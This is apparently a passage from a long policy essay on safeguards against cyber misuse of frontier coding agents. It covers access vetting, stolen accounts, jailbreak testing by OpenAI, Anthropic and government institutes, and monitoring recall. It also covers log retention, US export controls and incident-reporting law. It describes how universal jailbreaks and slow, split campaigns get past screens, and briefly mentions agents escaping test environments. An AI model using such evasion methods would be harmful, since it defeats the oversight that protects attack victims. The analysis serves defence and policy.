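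Approval doesn't cover client work either, although that is how testing firms earn their money. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service a firm sells and aims to review each one in about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give the client only finished results. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says ordinary Daybreak access doesn't cover security services offered to outsiders. OpenAI directs companies planning such services to a partner programme.

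Other people can't meet the requirements for verification. To verify as an individual with Anthropic, an applicant needs a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, although many people learn hacking as teenagers. It also requires a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and it is taking further steps to restrict access in places it considers high-risk. Anthropic considers whether the laws where an organisation operates could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible for organisations, but they effectively shut out individual researchers who live in the wrong country and can't change that.

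The process works well for some independent researchers. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying in September, before the tiers existed, after Claude Code switched models during a session with no offensive purpose. The application involved an identity check, some questions about the work and publicly verifiable evidence of it. Van de Meer got access and supports the restriction, writing that its absence would have been more worrying. But the evidence included a technical blog running since 2003. A talented beginner has nothing comparable, and a researcher whose work is confidential may have little to show.

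Rejected applicants can do little except reapply, which Anthropic allows after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or explain which check led to it. OpenAI has also removed some individual Blue users' access because of a fault in its own verification process, and asked them to reapply without guaranteeing that they would regain it. OpenAI's criteria now include an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the objective standards it promised in April. A large company is bound to look more useful on that measure than an unknown researcher. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, although the company says a purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

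The companies can reply that people without verified access still have some help. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review source code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. It had already announced $35 million in credits for open-source security work. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites open-source maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access.

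This is a fairly good answer for a maintainer who wants to fix her own code. It is much less useful to someone investigating other people's products, who often has no source code and must show that a flaw is real before the maker will act.

Providers could include more of these researchers by letting a bug bounty platform, university or open-source foundation vouch for people it knows. Providers could also run the exploit themselves on an isolated copy of the software and tell the researcher only whether it worked. The researcher could report the result to the software's maker, while an impostor would learn that the flaw was exploitable but would not receive the exploit.

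### Stolen accounts and vetted people who turn

A check at the start of a subscription shows who applied, but someone else may be using the account months later. Attackers already steal ordinary customers' API keys, and a verified account is a more attractive target because it has looser safeguards.

In the invented example, five attackers and 7,920 defenders passed the check. If other attackers took over 11 of the defenders' accounts, 16 attackers would have access. The harm they would do would equal the benefit of helping 8,000 defenders, which is more than the programme has, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Eleven accounts is about one in 720, so account security may matter as much as the initial check.

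This is why both companies have kept tightening their login rules. A hardware security key protects well against phishing because the secret it holds can't be copied or typed into a fake website. OpenAI does not accept a digital key stored on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute, and it can withdraw access if the owner turns off the extra protection. Hardware keys don't help if malware takes over a computer where the owner has already logged in.

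API keys are easier to steal, because programs often store them in files. Anthropic's Defense tier currently requires organisations to replace them at least every seven days. That is a big improvement on a key that works for years, but a week is long enough for a fast model to carry out several intrusions. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys in the Defense tier, and it recommends that programs prove their identity to get temporary credentials instead. OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber is also strong, because by default a stolen key works only from network addresses the customer has registered.

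Having more users also raises the risk that an account is taken over. If each account has a 0.5% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 75 accounts has a 31% chance of losing at least one, and an organisation with 25 has a 12% chance. The 0.5% is a guess, but the calculation supports Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users in its higher tiers. The Defense tier has no default limit, and on Team plans the tier applies to every user, including those who never do security work.

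A vetted person may also turn against an employer or client, or sell access. Background checks can reveal past convictions but can't predict what someone will do next year. An attacker could pass vetting without faking credentials by setting up a real testing firm. GTG-1002's operators only had to tell Claude that they worked for one. Under Anthropic's current rules, a similar group would need a business record, certified staff and evidence that Anthropic can check with an independent source. These requirements would deter most criminals, but a state could wait a year and hire two testers.

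Providers keep monitoring people after approving them, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A screen that flags break-ins would flag most of an honest tester's work, so screening for verified users needs to rely on other signs, such as a new location, an unusual volume of work or a target that doesn't belong to any of the tester's clients.

### Proof of permission for each target

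The user in the inventory project could pass every identity check and still have no right to try passwords on the addresses in her file. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Both programmes have made good progress on identifying users, but they still rely mainly on promises about targets and authorisation.

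In an example OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking a live website. The user's request gave the site's address but no evidence that its owner had agreed. OpenAI had presumably checked the user's organisation, and its rules forbid unauthorised tests, but an approved user targeting a competitor's site would have typed much the same request.

Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams for confirmation of approval, but its published requirements for testing firms don't include this, even though these firms attack other people's systems. A small firm may submit an old contract or client reference, which shows that it has had a client but not that its next target has agreed to be tested.

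A provider could ask for proof of scope before each engagement, in the form of a list of targets that their owner has confirmed. Testers and clients normally already sign a document that lists the systems, the permitted actions and the dates. The client could confirm the list directly to the provider, for instance by placing a code on its website to show that it controls the domain. The provider would attach the list to the project, hold any command aimed at a machine that isn't on it, and let the list expire on the last day of the test.

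OpenAI already advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised, and Codex can enforce such limits. But because the customer writes them, they protect against an agent that exceeds them but not a customer who lies about what is authorised. Confirmation from the target's owner would protect against both.

The check would have gaps. Many companies use the same private addresses inside their networks, so a match wouldn't prove that the agent was in the right network. Cloud services reassign public addresses, so an old list could include a stranger's server. An agent can also start a program that contacts machines the provider never sees. Some clients won't want to tell an AI company which of their systems are under test, and a red team that has to respond quickly can't wait days for approval. Bug bounty programmes are the easiest place to start, because companies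 that run them usually publish what researchers may test.

Proof of scope could also help some of the people that identity checks exclude. A student with a bank's written permission to test one server for a week is probably a smaller risk than a certified tester with no permission, and a provider could unlock the necessary work for that server and that week. This would be safest when the agent runs the tests itself. Giving the student an exploit to keep is riskier, because an attacker could authorise a test of his own server and then use the exploit on someone else's.

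## Testing whether the screen works

A provider has to stage its own attacks to find out how well its screen works, because a real attack that the screen misses looks like ordinary traffic. The tests should check whether the screen catches harmful work before the damage is done, lets benign work through and holds up against people determined to get past it.

A screen that does well on one of these counts may do poorly on the others. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's cyber safeguards had flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. A screen that flagged all security work would have caught all 410. The flags came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, but some exploits may have been well advanced by then. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 milestones, ending with running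 code of the attacker's choice, so Anthropic could have reported how many the model had passed when the safeguards flagged each run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more informative pair of figures, though for biology. The testing organisation SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's account of outside jailbreak testing doesn't give both figures for cyber use.

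Refusal rates are also a poor guide to how well a model withstands attackers who keep trying. Astra's rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test was 91.5%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail only about 41% of the time. The test left out the screen and used prompts designed to break earlier models, so the figure doesn't predict what an attacker would achieve against the full product. But the effect of repeated attempts explains why OpenAI has another test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

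### OpenAI's search for jailbreaks

Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden tasks without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

OpenAI began testing Astra with regression tests, which check whether old faults have come back. None of the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks. Automated searches did find some new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and is still testing them. One measured part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100 graphics processor for 23 years. That estimate includes only Astra's computing, not that of the models attacking it.

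Four private firms also tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock work that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of its skill the model retained. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which may be why they found jailbreaks and the firms did not. OpenAI doesn't say how long the firms worked on Astra or how many lesser jailbreaks they submitted.

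The system card for GPT-5.6 shows more clearly what a serious jailbreak can do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after further work, though that result applies only to this attack. The totals for GPT-5.6 and Astra aren't comparable, because OpenAI published only part of the figure for Astra.

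### What public institutes found

In every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agent tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

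AISI could read the exact policy wording and the screening model's reasoning, so a criminal might need weeks to do what AISI did in a few hours. But AISI's success after such a large automated search suggests that GPU-hours are a poor measure of how thoroughly a provider has searched.

Fable 5 did somewhat better, although the results are interim. According to AISI's statement in Anthropic's system card, its testers needed a few hours to get answers to single offensive questions. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods, and it warned against comparing these times with its results for other models. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts,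 and AISI's partial success after two or three days does not settle whether they do.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic's June changes. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but gives no figures. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It was more specific about the results of outside testing on earlier models, acknowledging that the two governments' testers had found a range of vulnerabilities in its classifiers before and after release.

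The AI Security Institute's (AISI) published tests of Astra do not show whether its screen works, because the simulations in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), like Zero Energy, ran with the cyber safeguards off. The public evidence about Astra's screen therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. AISI also warned in November that the way testers select attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

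### Skill, effort and the weaker model

Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks in a public competition. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but two people had each found a jailbreak that worked on a single simple task. Specialists at Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch safeguards, then used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Many attempts by the public can't replace testing by a few skilled people with time.

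Both groups attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.15% here. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from failures. A real attacker might also automate the work, which the participants could not do.

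Anthropic also built an automated attacker and gave it a set of short offensive tasks. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. According to SC Media, Anthropic cautioned that the tasks are "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage" and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex ones.

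Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually manage, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. But because other models can do these tasks, the 5% understates how many of them someone could have completed with Anthropic's help. Blocked requests usually go to Opus 4.8, on which the same attacker completed more than half the tasks.

### Rating a jailbreak

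Some jailbreaks produce one forbidden answer and others unlock almost everything, so a count of them is not very useful. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools |
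| Breadth | The same technique works for more kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | An attacker can find or obtain the technique more easily |

The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. Raising it matters for a jailbreak that scores low on two axes, because it is narrow and hard to find, but reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software. In the examples Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is level 4, and one that produces a textbook SQL injection is level 0.

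Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would score high for capability gain, and the other axes would add to that. Now that every scanner detects Log4Shell, the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain. A zero on that axis ends the scoring, so the jailbreak is level 0 however broad or easy it is.

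This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for tracking a screen over time, because the number of severe jailbreaks can fall as open-weight models catch up, even if the screen hasn't improved. A published rating should therefore include the date and the tools used for comparison. The choice of tools also gives a provider some room to rate its own failures leniently.

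### Live traffic and long projects

Staged tests use attacks that someone thought of, so they can't show what share of real attacks a screen catches. Real attacks are also too rare to estimate that share by reviewing a random sample of the sessions the screen let through. Each day, the hypothetical provider's screen catches 80 of 100 attacks and lets through about 980,000 sessions, including the other 20 attacks. Reviewers would have to read about 49,000 of those sessions to find one attack, which would take more than 8,000 hours at ten minutes per session.

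Attacks that other people discover give an easier way to estimate the screen's recall. Suppose victims, police and other companies report 40 campaigns in a year that used the provider's agent, and the provider's records show that the screen had already flagged 28 of them. That suggests a recall of 70%, although with only 40 cases the true figure could easily be between 55% and 82%. If the screen flagged 140 confirmed campaigns in total, a recall of 70% implies about 200 campaigns, of which the screen missed 60. The recall estimate is probably too high, because noisy attacks are easier for both victims and the screen to detect.

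Projects that last for days are a bigger gap in the tests. ExploitBench runs end after 300 turns and those of Anthropic's automated attacker after 400, whereas GTG-50029's campaign lasted a month. The trials of the stateful screen spread attacks over many accounts, but in simulated traffic. Most tests also set openly offensive tasks, so they would not show whether a screen can recognise a project like GTG-50029's search engine, which was mostly ordinary database work.

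A provider could hire one team of testers to carry out a whole project over two weeks, using ordinary accounts against a network built for the test, without warning the staff who review flags. A second team would do the same work with the network owner's documented permission. The screen should stop only the first team. If it treated both teams alike, the provider would learn at what point in the project it needed proof of permission. AISI could contribute by repeating Zero Energy, which takes far longer than most safeguard tests, with the safeguards on and skilled testers trying to keep the attack going.

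### Figures a provider could publish

Outsiders currently have to work from whatever the companies choose to report. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Its subject is how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not how the models behave. A few regular figures would allow a more direct judgement:

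| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Share of campaigns reported by others that the screen had already flagged | Recall on real attacks |
| Number of actions between the first harmful step and the block, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | Whether the screen acts in time |
| False positive rate for each kind of security work, per action and per session | The burden on defenders |
| Hours that expert testers needed for the first jailbreak at each severity level | The effort an attacker needs |
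| Time from the report of a jailbreak to a tested fix | How long a known weakness stays open |
| The same results after each change of model or classifier | Whether old tests still apply |

The last row matters because each model needs its own probe, so a good result for Astra doesn't carry over to its successor. Providers would also have to keep the test cases stable enough to compare releases, while adding new attacks so that the screen isn't tuned only to the old ones.

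OpenAI keeps parts of its safeguards report private because they could help attackers. That justifies withholding a working jailbreak or the exact policy wording, but a recall figure or a median delay would help an attacker very little. The number of hours testers took to find a jailbreak needs more explanation, because a provider could raise it simply by giving testers less access. The provider should also publish what the testers could see, how skilled they were and whether they could automate their attempts.

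## Who should run the checks and hold the records

Nearly every screen described so far belongs to the company that built the model. That company also writes the rules, sets the threshold, sells the product and hears the complaints. Other organisations could do some of this work, and a few have started.

| Operator | What it can see | What it must store | Its incentives | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
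| Model developer | All use of its own service, including activations and full reasoning | Recent sessions from many customers | Avoid a scandal, but keep customers | Outside testers and auditors, mostly by invitation |
| Cloud that resells the model | Use bought through it, and servers the customer rents | Recent sessions from its own customers | Sell computing | The developer and large customers, by contract |
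| Maker of the coding tool | The project and its edits, across several companies' models | Project history | Sell subscriptions | Customers, who can switch tools |
| Customer's security team | Its own staff's sessions, contracts and network logs | Its own logs | Protect the company, including its reputation | Management and industry regulators |
| Shared industry body | Whatever its members send | Case records and attackers' traces | Satisfy the members that fund it | Its members |
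| State | Company reports and its own intelligence | Reports, possibly for years | Stop attacks, but also gather intelligence | Courts and legislatures, if they learn of the mistake |

Whoever runs the model, usually the developer and sometimes a cloud company, has to do the live check, because nobody else can read the model's activations or hold back its output. It is less obvious who should keep the records, read the flags and correct the operator's mistakes.

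### Developers, clouds and coding tools

A developer has an incentive to screen too leniently. Its customers complain immediately when a false alarm interrupts their work, but the victims of a missed attack are rarely customers and may never learn which model the attacker used.

This can distort the threshold. The earlier break-even point, *F* / (*F* + *D*), compares the cost of a false alarm with all the damage that a correct block prevents. But suppose the developer feels the full cost of false alarms, through lost business, and only a share *s* of the damage. Its own break-even point is then

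*F* / (*F* + *s* × *D*)

For exploit writing, the earlier illustration gave a threshold of about 1%. A developer that bore only 5% of the damage would prefer a threshold of about 17%. Government pressure can lower the threshold a developer prefers. After the US forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic had a reason to block more than the expected damage would justify, because another jailbreak might have led to another withdrawal.

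Cloud companies already hold some of the records. Anthropic's models are available on Amazon Bedrock and on a Google-managed version of Google Cloud. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company is the data processor on both, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. An attacker who split a campaign between an Anthropic account and a Bedrock account would leave some of the records with Anthropic and the rest with Amazon, and neither company could connect them unless the two exchanged information.

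Splitting the work can also leave out a step. Anthropic's verification programme normally requires human review of automated flags. Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the programme only if they have an exemption from its retention rules.

The maker of an independent coding tool such as Cursor, which offers models from several developers, could notice a project that uses Claude for one step and GPT for the next. It can also keep a description of what each program does, which a screen needs in order to judge later commands. But attackers can write their own agent program and call the model directly, so the toolmaker's checks can supplement the model developer's but can't replace them.

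### Thirty days of confidential code

A coding agent may read unreleased source code, passwords left in settings files and, during a security test, a list of unfixed flaws. Under zero data retention, Anthropic screened each request separately and then discarded it. On 9 June 2026, it stopped offering zero data retention by default for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for prompts and outputs from Mythos, Fable and future models of similar ability, on every platform. Individual subscribers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their sessions.

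Anthropic wants the records because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The 30-day retention period is a compromise. GTG-50029's campaign would have just about fit within it, but if an attacker spread 60 sessions evenly over six months, the stored records would never contain more than about ten of them. Anthropic can keep flagged material for longer, but that helps only if the early sessions look suspicious enough to flag.

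By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access. The system deletes everything after 30 days except flagged material and anything the law requires Anthropic to keep. These measures protect well against curious employees but do less to reduce the collection's value to outsiders. A month of penetration testers' sessions amounts to a list of their clients' open flaws, which someone who broke into the store could use immediately. Police and opposing lawyers can also demand any records that the provider hasn't deleted.

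Verified security users have had the least choice about data retention. Anthropic's application form from the spring, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. The current programme also requires retention, because Anthropic wants to monitor people who have looser safeguards, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos may now join and keep it for work on its own systems only. A bank with its own contract can therefore keep its tests out of Anthropic's records, while a bug bounty hunter with an individual plan can't.

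Zero retention also doesn't cover file storage, code that runs on Anthropic's servers, or Anthropic's connector for outside tools. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its systems to block those features, so an agent could start using one in the middle of a project without anyone deciding that the code should be stored.

### Letting customers keep the records

Both large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now have a way to search for patterns without keeping the text themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing its version with early customers. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank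 that regulators class as globally important.

The customer stores prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic and look for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. A suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security staff collect the report and investigate. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the whole system. The product reached public beta in November.

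OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. The customer can either store the content or leave it with OpenAI, encrypted under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who objects can show OpenAI the content.

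The difference matters because the customer's interests sometimes conflict with the victim's. If a thief uses a company's stolen API key, the company wants to know and can replace the key within minutes. Its staff may recognise at once that work on a foreign hospital at three in the morning isn't theirs. Anthropic's arrangement works very well in this case. If an employee uses the agent to break into a competitor, the security team has the evidence, but the company may prefer to deal with the matter quietly. And if the customer is a front company for attackers, they learn from the alert what the screen noticed.

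OpenAI's arrangement is safer in the last case, since the company can close the account even if the customer ignores the alert. But OpenAI would have only a category and a severity level to act on, which is weak evidence for cutting off a business. The better design would combine the two arrangements. The customer would have a short time to explain a severe alert, and the developer would restrict the account if the customer gave no explanation or a second alert followed. Anthropic can reduce the risk from front companies by choosing carefully who is eligible, and its checks on individual requests continue regardless.

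When review moves to the customer, the alert queue becomes the customer's "to staff", as Help Net Security puts it in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people for this, but a software company with twelve employees may have nobody, in which case the safeguard's reports would go unread.

Customer-held storage also makes it harder to compare customers. The stateful screen groups similar requests from all users, but it can't do that if each customer's text is encrypted with a separate key. A developer could collect only the vectors, although these can reveal something about the original text. Comparing a few specific items, such as stolen passwords and lists of targets, might work better.

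### Washington's part so far

The US government has influenced what screens block without running a screen itself. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order about powerful models. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for those models' developers. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted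 partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause in Trump's order that disclaims "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos or Fable. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

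Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis surprised lawyers. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to control remote use. The law firm thought the stated risk, that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, had some basis in fact, but it found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

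The government relaxed the letter's restrictions in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and users around the world got Fable 5 back the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the reversal to the safeguards Anthropic had added. In effect, officials had obtained a stricter cyber screen, which also raised more false alarms for ordinary programmers, without publishing any standard for it to meet.

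S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the case rested on verbal evidence, with no reported evaluation by experts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was using the law against a company it had been feuding with over military uses of Claude. A published test result would have answered Cato's objection and weakened Transformer's suspicion, though neither criticism shows that the jailbreak was harmless. Anthropic intends its draft scale for rating jailbreaks partly to give companies and officials common terms for such disputes.

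The rules have not become much clearer. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government also helps choose users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, but Anthropic does not explain who makes the final decision.

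Even so, the state is not well suited to run the screen itself. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so a German manufacturer would have reason to object if the agency could read its engineers' sessions. The state is better placed to set duties for companies and to investigate the cases they report.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring a screen. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) must test the models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, lists offensive cyber use among the risks to assess and gives monitoring inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. A developer could choose other safeguards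 if they reduced the risk enough, so neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to screen sessions, let alone whole projects.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that promises in its plan to monitor for cyber misuse is then legally required to do so, but it chooses what to promise. The law's definition of catastrophe is also narrow. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved each important step, so their campaign would probably fall outside the definition regardless of how much they stole.

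New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, likewise deals with published safety plans and incident reports, and companies must file the reports within 72 hours. Congress may override parts of the state laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would create federal rules and temporarily block certain state ones.

A company that sells a coding agent in Europe and the United States can therefore comply with these laws without checking a project as a whole. Commercial contracts and fear of another letter from the Commerce Department currently give companies more reason to screen than these laws do.

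### Banks and DNA suppliers

Banks' duty to report suspicious transactions could serve as a model. For decades, the US Bank Secrecy Act has required them to send these reports to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, generally within 30 days of noticing the transaction. The law protects a bank from being sued by a customer it reports. It also lets banks share information about suspected money laundering with each other, with similar protection.

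Those protections would also work well for model developers. A developer that warns a hospital about an attack shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit from the attacker, and clear rules would let it tell a competitor which stolen keys to look for. A central office that received reports from several developers could also link the parts of a campaign that used all of their models.

Banks' duty to report every suspicion would work badly for AI providers. Banks risk penalties for reporting too little but almost never for reporting too much, and US financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. After two stages of screening, the hypothetical provider still had 76 attacks and 400 innocent sessions flagged each day. Reporting them all would send the authorities about 174,000 reports a year, of which 146,000 would concern innocent users and might include their employers' code.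 The law should therefore require a report only after a person has confirmed an attack. The report should be due within hours, because a model can compromise a simulated company network in less than a day.

Secrecy is a second problem, because a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a report. If developers had to follow the same rule, a researcher who lost access to a coding agent could not learn why, and Anthropic's plan to send alerts to the customer might be illegal.

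Companies that make DNA to order offer a different precedent. Since 2009, members of an industry consortium have checked both their customers and the sequences they order, comparing the sequences against known dangerous organisms. An expert reviews any match before the order ships. This resembles a two-stage screen with verified access, and it works without the state reading every order. To extend the practice, a 2024 US government framework asked federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, although the next administration ordered a revision. Governments could similarly buy coding agents only from companies whose screens an outsider has tested.

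A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. A sequence from the smallpox virus is dangerous whoever orders it, whereas a reviewer can't judge an Nmap command without knowing who owns the target. Both kinds of screening are weakened because neither a DNA supplier nor a coding-agent provider sees what a customer requests elsewhere.

### Sharing attackers' traces

An industry body could help with attacks that involve several companies' models, such as the compromise of Mexican government bodies in which the attackers used Claude and GPT. The executive order creates a clearinghouse, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says will coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. That would help defenders, but it would not link accounts across companies.

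Companies could compare stolen API keys, malware files, unusual target lists and the addresses of attackers' servers without exchanging whole sessions. A simple method is to share hashes, which are short codes computed from the original items. If two companies hold the same stolen key, they get the same hash, and nobody can recover a long random key from its hash. But hashing doesn't protect network addresses. IPv4, the older and still common kind, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone with a decent computer can hash them all and look up the match. For addresses and target names, companies could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which items they have in common and nothing about the others.

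It would be fairer for developers to share evidence about banned users and make their own decisions than to enforce a common ban list. Suppose five developers share a list of 1,000 banned users and 1% of the bans are wrong. If each developer bans everyone on the list, ten innocent people lose access to all five agents, each because of one company's mistake. Large competitors that agree on whom to refuse may also face problems under competition law. If they shared only the evidence, a match on a stolen key would lead a company to review the account instead of banning it automatically.

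### Warning victims and the police

Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's victims because it had the records. If the customer holds the records instead, the customer may be the only party that knows who the outside target is. Contracts that let customers hold the records should therefore require them to warn the target within a set time, such as a day, or to let the developer do so. This requirement would be hard to enforce against a dishonest customer, but a security officer at a bank could point to it if a manager wanted to keep quiet.

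The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but that directive doesn't require developers to report anything. After agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports from AI companies were insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious incidents. The same argument applies to confirmed intrusions by customers, since the public currently learns about them when the developer chooses to publish.

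### Audit and exclusion

An auditor can check claims that customers have to take on trust. For example, an auditor could examine 300 random entries in Anthropic's log of who opened which conversation. If every entry had a valid flag behind it, the share of improper accesses would probably be below 1%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to failed jailbreak attempts. The auditor could also review a random sample of bans.

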